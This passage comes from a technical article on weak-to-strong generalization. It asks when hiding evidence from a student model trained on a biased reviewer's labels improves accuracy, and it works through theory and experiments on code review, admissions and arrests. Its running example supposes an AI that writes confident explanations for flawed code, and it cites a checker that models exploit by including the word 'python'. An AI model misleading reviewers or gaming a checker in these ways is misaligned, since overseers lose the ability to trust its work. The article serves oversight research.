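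The earlier 2023 version proved a weaker statement. If the full-view model's predictions and the true outcome are not positively correlated among inputs with the same V, hiding W does no harm, and it helps if those predictions depend on W. This covers every case where the slope β is zero or negative.

An easier condition to apply comes from a corollary, which covers the case where W is a single number and the full-view prediction is linear in W. If W goes up with the label and down with the truth among inputs with the same V, or the reverse, then omitting W improves predictions of the truth. Omitting W also improves them if W has no relation to the truth on average. A team can compute W's relation to the label from its own data, so it needs outside knowledge only for W's relation to the truth.

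The paper shows how opposite signs can arise even when no one misreads the direction of a cue. In its example, a model uses a person's past arrests and neighbourhood to predict future arrests, as a stand-in for future crimes. Police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods for the same behaviour. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, and will probably commit fewer in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. Among people with the same record, living in a heavily policed area therefore predicts more arrests but fewer crimes.

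In the paper's simulation, arrests depend on behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, each with a weight of 0.4. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same record it has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future crimes. The simple model does better in this case, and also when the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour is small.

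The sign rule misses some cases where leaving out the neighbourhood is better, as the formulas in the supplement to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* show. The signs differ only while the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour is below about 0.09, but the slope stays below one half until the effect reaches about 0.38. Between those values, the neighbourhood does predict crime in the direction the arrest data suggest, and leaving it out is still better because the arrest data exaggerate the relation too much. The sign rule is safer than the one-half rule when the label and the truth aren't on the same scale, because it gives the same answer whatever the units of arrests and crimes.

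In code review, the sign rule would apply if the AI wrote longer and more confident explanations for changes it had struggled with. Among changes with the same test results, more confident explanations would then accompany worse code and higher scores. If more confident explanations accompany better code, the sign rule doesn't apply and the team has to estimate the slope.

The paper also identifies a kind of supervisor error that never justifies hiding evidence. If the label is the truth plus an error unrelated to V or W, a model that sees all the evidence does at least as well as one that sees only part of it. This also follows from the break-even condition, because such an error has the same average for every input, so e is constant and its variance within a view is zero. A hasty or uniformly generous reviewer produces poor labels, but hiding the explanation from the student would discard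 information without removing any error.

That proposition covers only errors that add to the truth, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong answer on a random 20% of changes. Then g is 0.2 + 0.6f, so her average answers are closer together than the truth is. Changes that are correct 70% and 50% of the time get a yes 62% and 50% of the time. The slope of f on g is 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is well above one half, so hiding the explanation hurts. The slope stays above 1 for any rate of random mistakes below 50%. Hiding can help only when the reviewer's mistakes depend on the explanation.

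### Measuring the gain against the supervisor

Li and Cai prove a similar identity for students that see everything but can represent only some of it. Their student picks, from a linear family of functions, the one closest to the supervisor's labels in squared error. Its gain is the supervisor's squared error minus its own, and they show that

gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent − the part of the truth that it can't represent.

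A restricted student fits this description because functions of V alone form such a family. These functions can't represent how the error or the truth varies within a view, so the identity becomes E[Var(e | V)] − E[Var(f | V)]. The result is the same whether the student can't see W or can see it but can't use it.

It also explains why Li and Cai's two equally accurate supervisors produce students with errors of 3 and 6. Both students fail to represent part of the truth, which adds 2 to each one's error. Each supervisor's error is 5, made up of one part of size 4 and one of size 1. The first student drops the larger part and inherits the smaller, while the second does the reverse.

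Whether hiding evidence helps depends on the supervisor's average squared error, the information lost, and how much of her error the visible evidence predicts. If her average squared error is 0.04 and the information loss is 0.01, the gain can be anything from −0.01, when the visible evidence predicts all of her error, to 0.03, when it predicts none.

Li and Cai's gain compares a student with its own supervisor, which is the right comparison for a team choosing between using the reviewer's scores directly and training a student on them. A team choosing between a restricted student and a full-view student needs to compare those two students' errors instead, and the two comparisons agree only if the full-view student has the same error as the supervisor. Neither comparison measures how close a student comes to what it would have learned from correct labels. For the restricted student, that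 shortfall is the residual supervisor error, and its size is independent of the gain. A student can therefore match what correct labels would have taught it and still be worse than its supervisor, because the supervisor had information that the student couldn't see.

#### What disagreement with the supervisor reveals

Under certain conditions, a team can estimate a minimum for the student's gain over its supervisor without knowing the truth. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) defines the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and proves that the student beats its supervisor by at least the misfit. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and that its family of functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the family also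 belongs to it.

Their argument is geometric. It treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as three points, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. Training moves the student to the point in its family closest to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could take a small step toward the truth, stay inside its family, and end up closer to the supervisor than the closest point. Pythagoras's theorem then implies that the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

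A restricted student meets the assumption about the truth only when W adds nothing to V. In general, its misfit is E[Var(g | V)], and the one-half rule becomes

gain = misfit × (1 − 2β).

The gain equals the misfit when β is zero, and the misfit is all loss when the supervisor is perfect and β is 1. Charikar and colleagues saw both extremes in simulations with small neural networks. When a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, the gain was almost exactly the misfit. When they swapped the roles, the misfit matched the accuracy lost.

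They also tested the result on molecular property data, with supervisors of eight sizes. On one data set, they predicted each student's error by subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error. The actual errors were higher than predicted in all eight cases, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1. A positive β or a limited number of labels would produce this gap. The student with the lowest predicted error still had the lowest actual error. Their second theorem covers students that can only approximate the truth. It adds a penalty that grows with the square root of the remaining distance from the truth, which for a restricted student is the information loss.

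Charikar and colleagues ask whether developers should look for supervisors with a large misfit. Misfit would be a poor guide to how much evidence to hide, because it grows whenever the team hides more. In the linear example with b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the copying student has a misfit of 0 and an error of 0.25. Hiding W raises the misfit to 0.64 and lowers the error to 0.09. Hiding V as well makes the student predict the same number for every change, which gives it the largest misfit of the three, 1.64, and also the largest error, 1.09.

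Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to other losses, including the log loss that developers use to train classifiers. They still assume that the student can represent the truth and that its model family is convex, though they also prove an approximate version for non-convex families. Their guarantee requires the student to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its own predictions in the position the labels normally take. The order matters because this divergence, which measures the extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is right, isn't symmetric.

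The direction of training matters for a restricted student because it determines how the student averages the reviewer's scores. Suppose a change is correct 60% of the time whatever the explanation, but the reviewer scores it 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the explanation. Ordinary training averages the probabilities and gives 0.6, which is right because the reviewer's errors cancel on that scale. The reversed version averages the log-odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p), where the errors don't cancel, and gives 0.66. The student still beats the reviewer by exactly the misfit, as the theorem states, but it keeps some of her bias.

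Under log loss, hiding the evidence breaks even when the two students have the same excess loss. For a full-view student, the excess loss is the divergence between f and g. For a restricted student trained in the ordinary way, it is the information loss I(Y; W | V) plus the divergence between E[f | V] and E[g | V]. On changes that fail a single test, the excess loss is 0.174 bits for the full-view student and 0.030 bits for the restricted one. The ratio is nearly six, compared with four under squared error. Log loss penalizes the reviewer's overconfident 0.9 more heavily, so it makes hiding look slightly better here.

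### If the full-view student doesn't copy

The comparison so far assumes that the full-view student learns all of the supervisor's error. Students in experiments usually do better. Suppose the full-view student learns the truth and only a fraction k of the systematic error, so it predicts f + ke. Its mean squared error falls from E[e²] to k²E[e²]. In the linear example with b = 0.3, c = 0.5 and independent cues, the full-view error is 0.25k² and the restricted error is still 0.09, so hiding the evidence gives a lower error only when k exceeds 0.6.

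If both students copy the same fraction k of the error they can see, hiding helps when k²E[Var(e | V)] exceeds E[Var(f | V)]. For changes that fail a single test, these variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so k has to be above one half. When the two variances are nearly equal, hiding does more harm than good if the students resist copying even slightly.

The experiments by Burns and colleagues give a rough estimate of k. Their students recovered about half of the gap on language tasks and a tenth on reward modelling. If those shares carried over to squared error, k² would be about 0.5 and 0.9, and k about 0.7 and 0.95, both above 0.6. The conversion is imprecise because the experiments measured accuracy, and a student may resist some of its supervisor's errors much better than others. The relevant k is the share of the error from W that the student absorbs. If the student already ignores the reviewer's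 weakness for a confident tone, hiding the explanation loses information without fixing any of the student's errors.

The reason for the resistance matters too. A student may have learned in earlier training what good code looks like and so discount the reviewer's mistakes, which is close to learning f + ke. But regularization (a penalty on large weights) and stopping training early also keep a student from fitting its labels fully, and neither distinguishes truth from error. In a minimal example from Li and Cai, the student always learns half of what its labels show. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student learns 1, which is correct. With a correct label of 1, it would learn only one half.

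In the linear example, such a student would learn V in full, because the tests are easy to use, and a fraction t of the supervisor's weight on W. With b = 0.3, the supervisor's weight on W is 0.8, so the student's is 0.8t. At t = 1 the student copies the supervisor, and at t = 0.375 it gives W the correct weight and has no error. Hiding W is equivalent to setting t to zero, which gives a smaller error than the full view only when t is above 0.75. In general, hiding W is better when t exceeds twice the within-view slope, which reduces to the one-half rule at t = 1.

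Both k and t can vary for the same student. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, copying got worse as training went on. A team that has many labels, trains for a long time and can't tell when to stop is closer to the copying case, so it has more to gain from hiding the explanation than a team that stops early.

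## What changes when the student gives yes-or-no verdicts?

Under squared error, the restricted student's loss includes all the supervisor error that the visible evidence still predicts. A student that only approves or rejects changes may lose nothing from that error, because even large errors in an estimate can leave every verdict unchanged. For example, if changes that pass the tests are correct 80% of the time, approving them is the right verdict, and a student that estimates 56% still approves them.

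### The majority rule

If the reviewer marks each change "correct" or "faulty" instead of scoring it, a student that sees only V learns, with enough labels, to give the more common label at each V. This is the best verdict possible from V as long as the more common label is also the one that is true more often, however narrow the majority is.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves this rule for any number of possible answers. The classifier that is most accurate on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true labels if the noise leaves the most likely answer for each input unchanged, and no weaker condition on the noise guarantees this.

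One kind of reviewer always meets the condition. She gives the right label with probability q, which is above one half. Among correct changes she is right equally often whatever the test results, and the same holds, with the same q, among faulty ones. Write p(V) for the true chance that a change with test results V is correct. The change can get the label "correct" because it is correct and she is right, which has probability q·p(V), or because it is faulty and she is wrong, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p(V)). The two add up to

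chance of a "correct" label at V = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(p(V) − 0.5).

The reviewer's mistakes pull the chance of a yes toward one half but never past it. If she is right 60% of the time, the chance ends up a fifth as far from one half as it was. The ranking of the changes stays the same even if nobody knows her error rate, as *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) points out. This guarantee applies to the best possible rule, which some training methods fail to find. The paper notes that AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, performs poorly with this kind of noise.

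### A reviewer who follows the explanation

In the earlier code-review example, half of all changes are correct, tests are right 80% of the time and explanations are right 60% of the time. If the reviewer ignores the tests and marks a change "correct" whenever its explanation is confident, q is 0.6.

The explanation fully determines her label. A full-view student therefore learns to follow the explanation and scores 60%, as she does.

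The restricted student sees the label "correct" on 56% of passing changes (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 44% of failing changes. The supervisor's labels agree with the tests only slightly more often than a coin would, but the majority label matches the test result in both groups, so the student learns to approve what passes and scores 80%. With these numbers the explanations add nothing to accuracy, and hiding them raises the score by 20 points even though 40% of the labels are wrong.

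The student's probabilities are still poor, although this doesn't affect its verdicts. It predicts 0.56 where the true probability is 0.8. The remaining supervisor error, measured as squared error, is 0.058, about 14 times the information loss.

For a reviewer like this, hiding the evidence helps if the tests alone are more accurate than she is, because the full-view student is as accurate as she is and the restricted student is as accurate as the tests allow. This break-even point is simpler than the one-half rule for squared error. If she were right 85% of the time, hiding what she relied on would lower the student's accuracy from 85% to 80%. This assumes that the evidence determines her labels. If some of her mistakes were random even to a student that saw everything, the full-view student would average them out and be more accurate than she is.

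### Where the independence comes from, and how it fails

Using one source of evidence to label examples for a learner that sees only another goes back at least to Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They wanted to classify university web pages from two sources, the words on a page and the words in links that point to it. If the two sources are independent among pages of the same type, a weak guess based on the links acts as a randomly corrupted label for a learner that reads only the page. They proved that such a learner can reach any desired accuracy from a weak initial guess and unlabelled pages, if it can learn the task from randomly corrupted labels. They also assumed that each source alone is enough to classify pages perfectly, an assumption that tests with 80% accuracy don't meet.

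Blum and Mitchell thought the strength of their theorem suggested that their independence assumption was "not really so plausible after all". Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to the assumption in the setting where one model labels data for another. The weaker model's label is a fixed function of the input, so for a student that sees the same input, there is no noise, and each input always gets the right label or always gets the wrong one. Their objection is correct for the full-view student. Hiding the explanation makes independence possible, because the label no longer depends only on what the student sees, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

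When independence fails, the student's accuracy can drop abruptly. Suppose the AI hedges more when its changes are well tested, so that only 45% of passing changes come with a confident explanation and get the label "correct". Because that is less than half, the restricted student rejects all passing changes and is right on 20% of them. At 55%, it would accept them all and be right on 80%. Under squared error, the same ten-point shift in the labels would have raised the student's error only moderately. On hard inputs, where the tests may be unreliable too, the share labeled "correct" can fall on the wrong side of one half for a whole class of changes.

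A reviewer can also be wrong more often about one kind of change than the other. Suppose the AI sounds confident about 80% of its correct changes and 60% of its faulty ones. The reviewer is still right 60% of the time overall, but she marks 76% of passing changes and 64% of failing ones "correct". Because the majority label is "correct" everywhere, the restricted student approves everything and scores 50%, while a student that copies her scores 60%.

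The team can correct this by moving the student's cutoff from 50% to the reviewer's overall approval rate, 70%. The student's predicted approval probability is above 70% for passing changes and below it for failing ones, so it scores 80% again. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that an equivalent method works when exactly half of the cases are truly positive, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. If the split is uneven or the task has more than two answers, the best classifier can't be learned without knowing the error rates. They add that noisy labels alone can't be used to tell whether the true split is even.

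### Evidence from trained models

Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random mistakes on a set of science questions. Their supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of a language model's internal features, and their student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead used true answers as labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. They also randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student then came close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, which means that it averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

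Reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker rewards the answers it accepts, offers a related test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. In theory, random mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 2q − 1 when both rates are 1 − q. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed at an error rate of 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%.

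Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts at a problem. Performance fell by no more than one point on average when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and by about two points at 30%. At 40% (q = 0.6), the share of programs that passed every test fell from 81% to 76%. They had only 90 evaluation problems and few training runs, so the true losses could be larger. They also redrew the inversions each time a problem came up, whereas a checker that misjudged the same problem every time would give the model a consistent error to learn.

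### The price in labels

Although a narrow majority is enough, the student needs many labels to find it. Among n labels for passing changes, the share that are "correct" scatters around 0.56 with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. For 95% confidence that the majority is on the right side, the margin of 0.06 has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, by the normal approximation. In general,

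n ≈ (1.645 × 0.5 / margin)² ≈ 0.68 / margin².

That gives about 190 labels each for passing and failing changes. With accurate labels, the margin would be 0.3 and about 8 would be enough. The margin is the product of 2q − 1 and the distance of p(V) from one half, so the effects of weak tests and a weak reviewer multiply. Halving either factor quadruples the number of labels needed. The table gives the number needed for each distinct test result.

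| Reviewer right | Labels if tests are 80% right | Labels if tests are 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 190 |
| 70% | 47 | 420 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,700 |
| 55% | 750 | 6,800 |
| 51% | 19,000 | 170,000 |

Hiding the evidence can improve accuracy even without 95% confidence. With about 13 labels per test result, the majority label in the example is right two times in three, and the restricted student's expected accuracy is 60%, already equal to the copying student's.

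Real test results are more varied than a single pass or fail. Twenty tests have about a million possible patterns of results, so few patterns will occur 190 times, and the student has to learn a rule that covers many of them. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that picks, from a finite list of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If each label is wrong at random with probability η, a rule that errs on a fraction ε of inputs disagrees with the labels more often than the right rule does, by ε(1 − 2η). The learner has to detect that gap, which at an error rate of 40% is a fifth of what it would be with clean labels.

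*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite families of rules. The number of labels needed grows with the flexibility of the family and with the inverse square of the distance between the error rate and one half, and no method can improve on this by much. Raising the error rate from zero to 40% therefore multiplies the number of labels by about 25. The increase is larger in the code review because the tests themselves are sometimes wrong. The reviewer's labels differ from the test verdicts 44% of the time, which multiplies the number of labels by about 70.

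This is feasible because the errors are random. Angluin and Laird recount a result by Kearns and Li that when an adversary places errors as harmfully as possible, no learner can get its own error rate below the rate of errors in its data.

Training the student takes the most labels where p(V) is close to one half. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, measured how many examples lie in a thin strip around a classifier's decision boundary. Across 40 image-sorting tasks, this measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the number of labels that training took. But mistakes near one half matter least. If changes of some kind are correct 51% of the time, the wrong verdict lowers accuracy on them by only two points, so a team can usually leave such cases unresolved.

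### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, approving a faulty change has counted the same as rejecting a good one. If approved code goes to customers, a team may want to approve a change only when it is at least 85% likely to be correct. That cutoff is right if approving a faulty change is nearly six times (0.85/0.15) as bad as rejecting a good one.

With the higher cutoff, losing the explanation changes verdicts again. A change that passes the tests is correct 80% of the time, which is below the cutoff, so a student that sees only the tests should never approve anything, even if it has learned from perfect labels. A student that also sees the explanation should approve passing changes with a confident explanation, because these are correct 86% of the time. Of every 100 changes, 28 qualify, and 24 of those are correct. The explanation affects the verdict on passing changes whenever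 the cutoff is between 73% and 86%, and on failing changes when it is between 14% and 27%.

The restricted student also loses its resistance to noise when costs are unequal. With a cutoff of 70%, it should accept passing changes, but it rejects them because it has learned from the reviewer's labels that they are "correct" 56% of the time. Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, show that applying a cutoff α to labels with error rate ρ amounts to applying a cutoff of (α − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) to the truth. For a cutoff of 70% and an error rate of 40%, this is 150%, which no change can reach. Only a cutoff of 50% is unaffected by the noise. A team can correct for this by lowering the cutoff on the labels to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 54%, which the passing changes clear, but it has to know q to do so, which it didn't with equal costs.

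The next table counts the cost of mistakes per 100 changes, with a rejected good change as the unit.

| Student | Cost if both mistakes are equally bad | Cost at the 85% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full-view, reviewer's labels | 40 | 133 |
| Restricted, reviewer's labels, majority verdict | 20 | 67 |
| Restricted, correct cutoff | 20 | 50 |
| Full-view, accurate labels, correct cutoff | 20 | 49 |

With an 85% cutoff, the explanation reduces the loss only slightly because 86% is barely above the cutoff. With an 80% cutoff, where approving a faulty change is four times as bad as rejecting a good one, the explanation would reduce the loss from 50 to 42.

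A student gets this benefit only if it learns from accurate labels. The reviewer marks a change "correct" whenever its explanation is confident, whether or not the change passes the tests. A full-view student trained on her labels can't learn that, among confidently explained changes, those that pass are correct 86% of the time and those that fail 27%, so it approves both. At the 85% cutoff, it does much worse than a student that rejects everything.

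## What have experiments with restricted inputs found?

The break-even rules assume that a student learns exactly what its labels teach. Real students may copy their labels less closely, and may fail to reconstruct hidden evidence even when a perfect learner could do so from the visible evidence. Only experiments can show how much this matters. The best-known ones changed the supervisor's mistakes but not the student's input, so they bear on why hiding evidence might help. A few others removed some of the student's inputs and compared its predictions with something more accurate than its labels.

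### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for the same questions. One set came from a small model, as in their main experiments. They made the other five by flipping enough true answers to match the small model's error rate. They flipped answers at random in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on the shortest in a third. For the last two, they used a strong model trained on true answers. In one set they flipped the answers to the questions it was least sure about, and in the other, the answers to those it got right with the most confidence.

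The six sets of labels were equally accurate, but the share of the gap that the student recovered varied widely among them. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random. When the mistakes were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's errors, presumably because length is easy to detect. A reviewer who overrates long explanations would make mistakes that are similarly easy to learn.

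These tests support the reasoning behind hiding evidence from the student, but they don't test the method itself, because every student saw the whole question. In the science-question test by Burns and colleagues, only the supervisor's input was restricted. Students generalize well when the supervisor's errors are random, but Burns and colleagues warned that people will make very different errors when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

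They also found that adding random noise to a small model's labels made students imitate the labels less well, especially early in training, but the students ended up no better. Hiding evidence, by contrast, turns some of the existing mistakes into noise.

Later work on this has been mostly theoretical. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and attributes the student's limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It concludes, with support from experiments on language models, that a student should not be trained too much on a weak supervisor's labels. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students under squared error, even full knowledge of how several supervisors' raw errors overlap may not rule out any feasible value of the student's error.

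### Putting the supervisor's answer in the question

Burns and colleagues also tried making imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the small model had judged the answer correct and asked for the student's judgment. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Their best method for language tasks rewards the student for confident answers even when they contradict the supervisor. The share of the gap it recovered fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

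This experiment can be read in reverse, as a test of hiding evidence. Both students train on the same labels, but only one sees the supervisor's answer. When the answer is hidden, the student recovers a fifth of the gap instead of copying its supervisor almost perfectly.

The formulas for unlimited labels predict that hiding the extra sentence makes no difference. The small model worked out its answers from the question, so a perfect learner could reproduce every mistake from the question alone, and the information loss and the error removed are both zero. In practice, students had trouble inferring the small model's mistakes from the question but could easily read them off the sentence. Hiding evidence can therefore help even when the visible evidence determines the supervisor's error, if the student cannot easily work that error out. This benefit is less reliable than the benefit described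 by the formulas, because a more capable student with more labels might learn to infer the error.

The sentence was also a much more obvious cue than an explanation would be, because it contained the label itself. With an explanation, a student has to learn how the reviewer's score depends on it.

### How much do students copy?

A simple student trained on many labels can copy its supervisor almost completely. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained transparent models to predict the outputs of existing risk scores. One score estimated whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon, giving 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features no weight.

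Tan and colleagues did the same for COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and compared the student with a model trained on actual outcomes. The student rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted, though they note that the outcomes might be biased too. These supervisors were probably easy to copy because a formula always gives the same score for the same inputs.

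Language models copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2023 experiments with openly available models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. They also trained a second version of each student on true answers, to see what it could learn from perfect supervision. On test questions that this second version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% correctly. If the tasks were yes-or-no questions, as in the 2023 experiments, the student repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%. The students were trained with the method that rewards confident answers, so ordinary training would probably have produced more copying.

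On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true answers got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. It had learned things from the supervisor that true answers hadn't taught it. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy, supervisors scored 79.2%, and students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels. Training on true answers brought them to 86.3%, and Goel and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 89.2% for a student that combined its own knowledge with all of its supervisor's. Some of a supervisor's extra knowledge may come from the evidence that a team plans to hide. A restricted student can't apply that knowledge to a particular case, because it can't see what distinguishes the case.

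#### Supervisors unlike the student

Goel and colleagues asked whether students gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes. Their similarity measure is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. Across supervisor-student pairs and tasks, the correlation between similarity before training and the student's gain was −0.85. But students also gain more when the supervisor has higher accuracy relative to their own, and after adjusting for the difference in accuracy the correlation was −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

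A student can resist a supervisor's mistake if it has knowledge that points the other way. If the student would make the same mistake anyway, the supervisor's label only reinforces it. This suggests that the full-view student's worst errors are those it shares with the supervisor, and hiding evidence may not help much with them. For instance, if both models misread the test results in the same way, the restricted student can predict the error from the evidence it still sees, so it learns the error too.

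Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The correlations can't show that making a student less like its supervisor would increase its gain. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make models less similar without harming their capabilities. Hiding evidence isn't a clean test because it makes a student's errors less like its supervisor's but also takes information away.

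Some errors of AI supervisors depend on evidence that a team could hide. When Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' written answers, the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). If the favouritism comes from the wording of the answers, a team might keep the student from learning it by showing it only each answer's final result, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

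### The admissions study

Isley and colleagues compared student models trained on the same biased labels with and without certain inputs. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20 points, mostly between 10 and 17, and the study treated these scores as the truth. To make the biased labels, the team added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so at the highest setting a man had an average advantage of 5 points over an equally good woman.

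They described the applications to the student models in two ways. One was a text embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that a language model computed to represent the résumé, essays, letters and transcripts. The other was a rubric of 396 measures that a language model filled in from the same documents. Of these, 335 concerned academic record, 39 the recommendation letters, 14 the essays and 8 work history. The rubric left out gender and other demographic facts. The student models were linear models with a penalty on large weights, and the team always tested them on applications left out of training.

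The full-view student had both the rubric and the embeddings, while the restricted student had only the rubric. The full-view student was better at predicting the biased labels, but the restricted student predicted the officers' original scores better than both the full-view student and a student that had only the embeddings. The difference in squared error between the full-view and restricted students closely matched the value given by the formula behind the one-half rule, from *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

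If the program admitted the 20% of applicants ranked highest by the embedding-only student, the share of women in the admitted class fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the class had lower original scores. Ranking by the rubric-only student produced the most balanced classes and the highest original scores.

To measure copying, Isley and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and other marks of gender in each application and compared the student's scores for the male and female versions. By their formula, the embedding-only student scores the male version 0.912 × 2b − 0.67 points higher, and the measured differences fit this almost perfectly. At b = 2.5, switching an application from female to male raises its score by about 3.9 points, so the student reproduces most of the 5-point bias.

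The −0.67 in the formula means that the embedding-only student favoured the female versions even at b = 0, when no bias had been added to the labels. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings miss something relevant to the score and related to gender, perhaps past academic performance, so the student uses gender as a stand-in. The student with both kinds of input showed virtually no such bias. A team that hides useful evidence could create the same problem, because the student may replace the missing evidence with a cruder cue.

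#### Why redaction fell short

After names, pronouns and similar marks were redacted, a model could still tell a man's application from a woman's 81.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% before. These accuracies give a rough estimate of how much of the bias a student could learn from the text, assuming equal numbers of men and women and a gender estimate whose scores follow a bell curve in each group. The original text would predict about 92% of the variance of an error that depends only on gender, and the redacted text about 29%, so redaction would remove roughly 70% of the squared error due to gender bias. At b = 2.5, the remaining error would typically be about 1.3 points per application.

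Swapping names and pronouns can't detect this remaining bias. Redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the student scores them the same and passes the audit, even though it still scores actual women lower because of subtler patterns in their writing. In the code review example, if a team stripped the confident adjectives from explanations and then found that adding them back made no difference, it wouldn't learn whether the student can still recognize a persuasive explanation.

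#### How far the result carries

The bias in this study was artificial and had a single cause. Real officers may undervalue something in the rubric itself. Isley and colleagues give the example that if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, a student model may learn to give public service too little weight. Omitting gender from the rubric doesn't prevent this, though the stable gender balance of the admitted classes suggests the effect was small here.

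Information loss was also unusually small in this study, because the officers' own scores were treated as the correct answers and the researchers built the rubric with the officers. To do so, they read the officers' guidelines, watched them evaluate applications and sat in on committee discussions.

The rubric's advantage may not have come entirely from removing bias. Its admitted classes were the best across the whole range of b, including zero, where the labels contained random noise but no systematic error. The student with both kinds of input took in about 1,400 numbers per example and had at most 1,112 examples, so it was probably harder to train well. Part of the rubric's lead at higher values of b may have the same cause, in which case that part would shrink with more labels.

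### Arrests and patients

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* includes two case studies with real labels. The first uses 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The fuller model predicted whether a person would be arrested again from their age, their number of earlier arrests, and whether their latest arrest was in a heavily policed area. The simpler model left out the area.

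Nobody knows which of these people really committed further offences, so the researchers simulated it. They set the log-odds of a new offence to

−1 − age/100 + (earlier arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the area is heavily policed).

The first three terms roughly match the pattern of rearrests in the data, and ρ is an assumed value for how much the area matters. For a 30-year-old with two earlier arrests in a lightly policed area, the chance of a new offence is 43%. In a heavily policed area, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

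The researchers measured how often each model gave the higher risk to the offender when comparing a random offender with a random non-offender. The simpler model won when ρ was negative, and the fuller model won when ρ was sufficiently positive. By the one-half rule, the switch should come roughly where ρ is half the weight that the area has in predicting arrests. (This is only approximate, because the rule is for squared error and the study scored the models on ranking.)

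The researchers chose what counted as true in the arrest study, so it can't show whether leaving the area out is the right choice for police data. It does show that the same 25,918 records can support either leaving the area out or keeping it in, depending on an assumption that can't be checked with those records.

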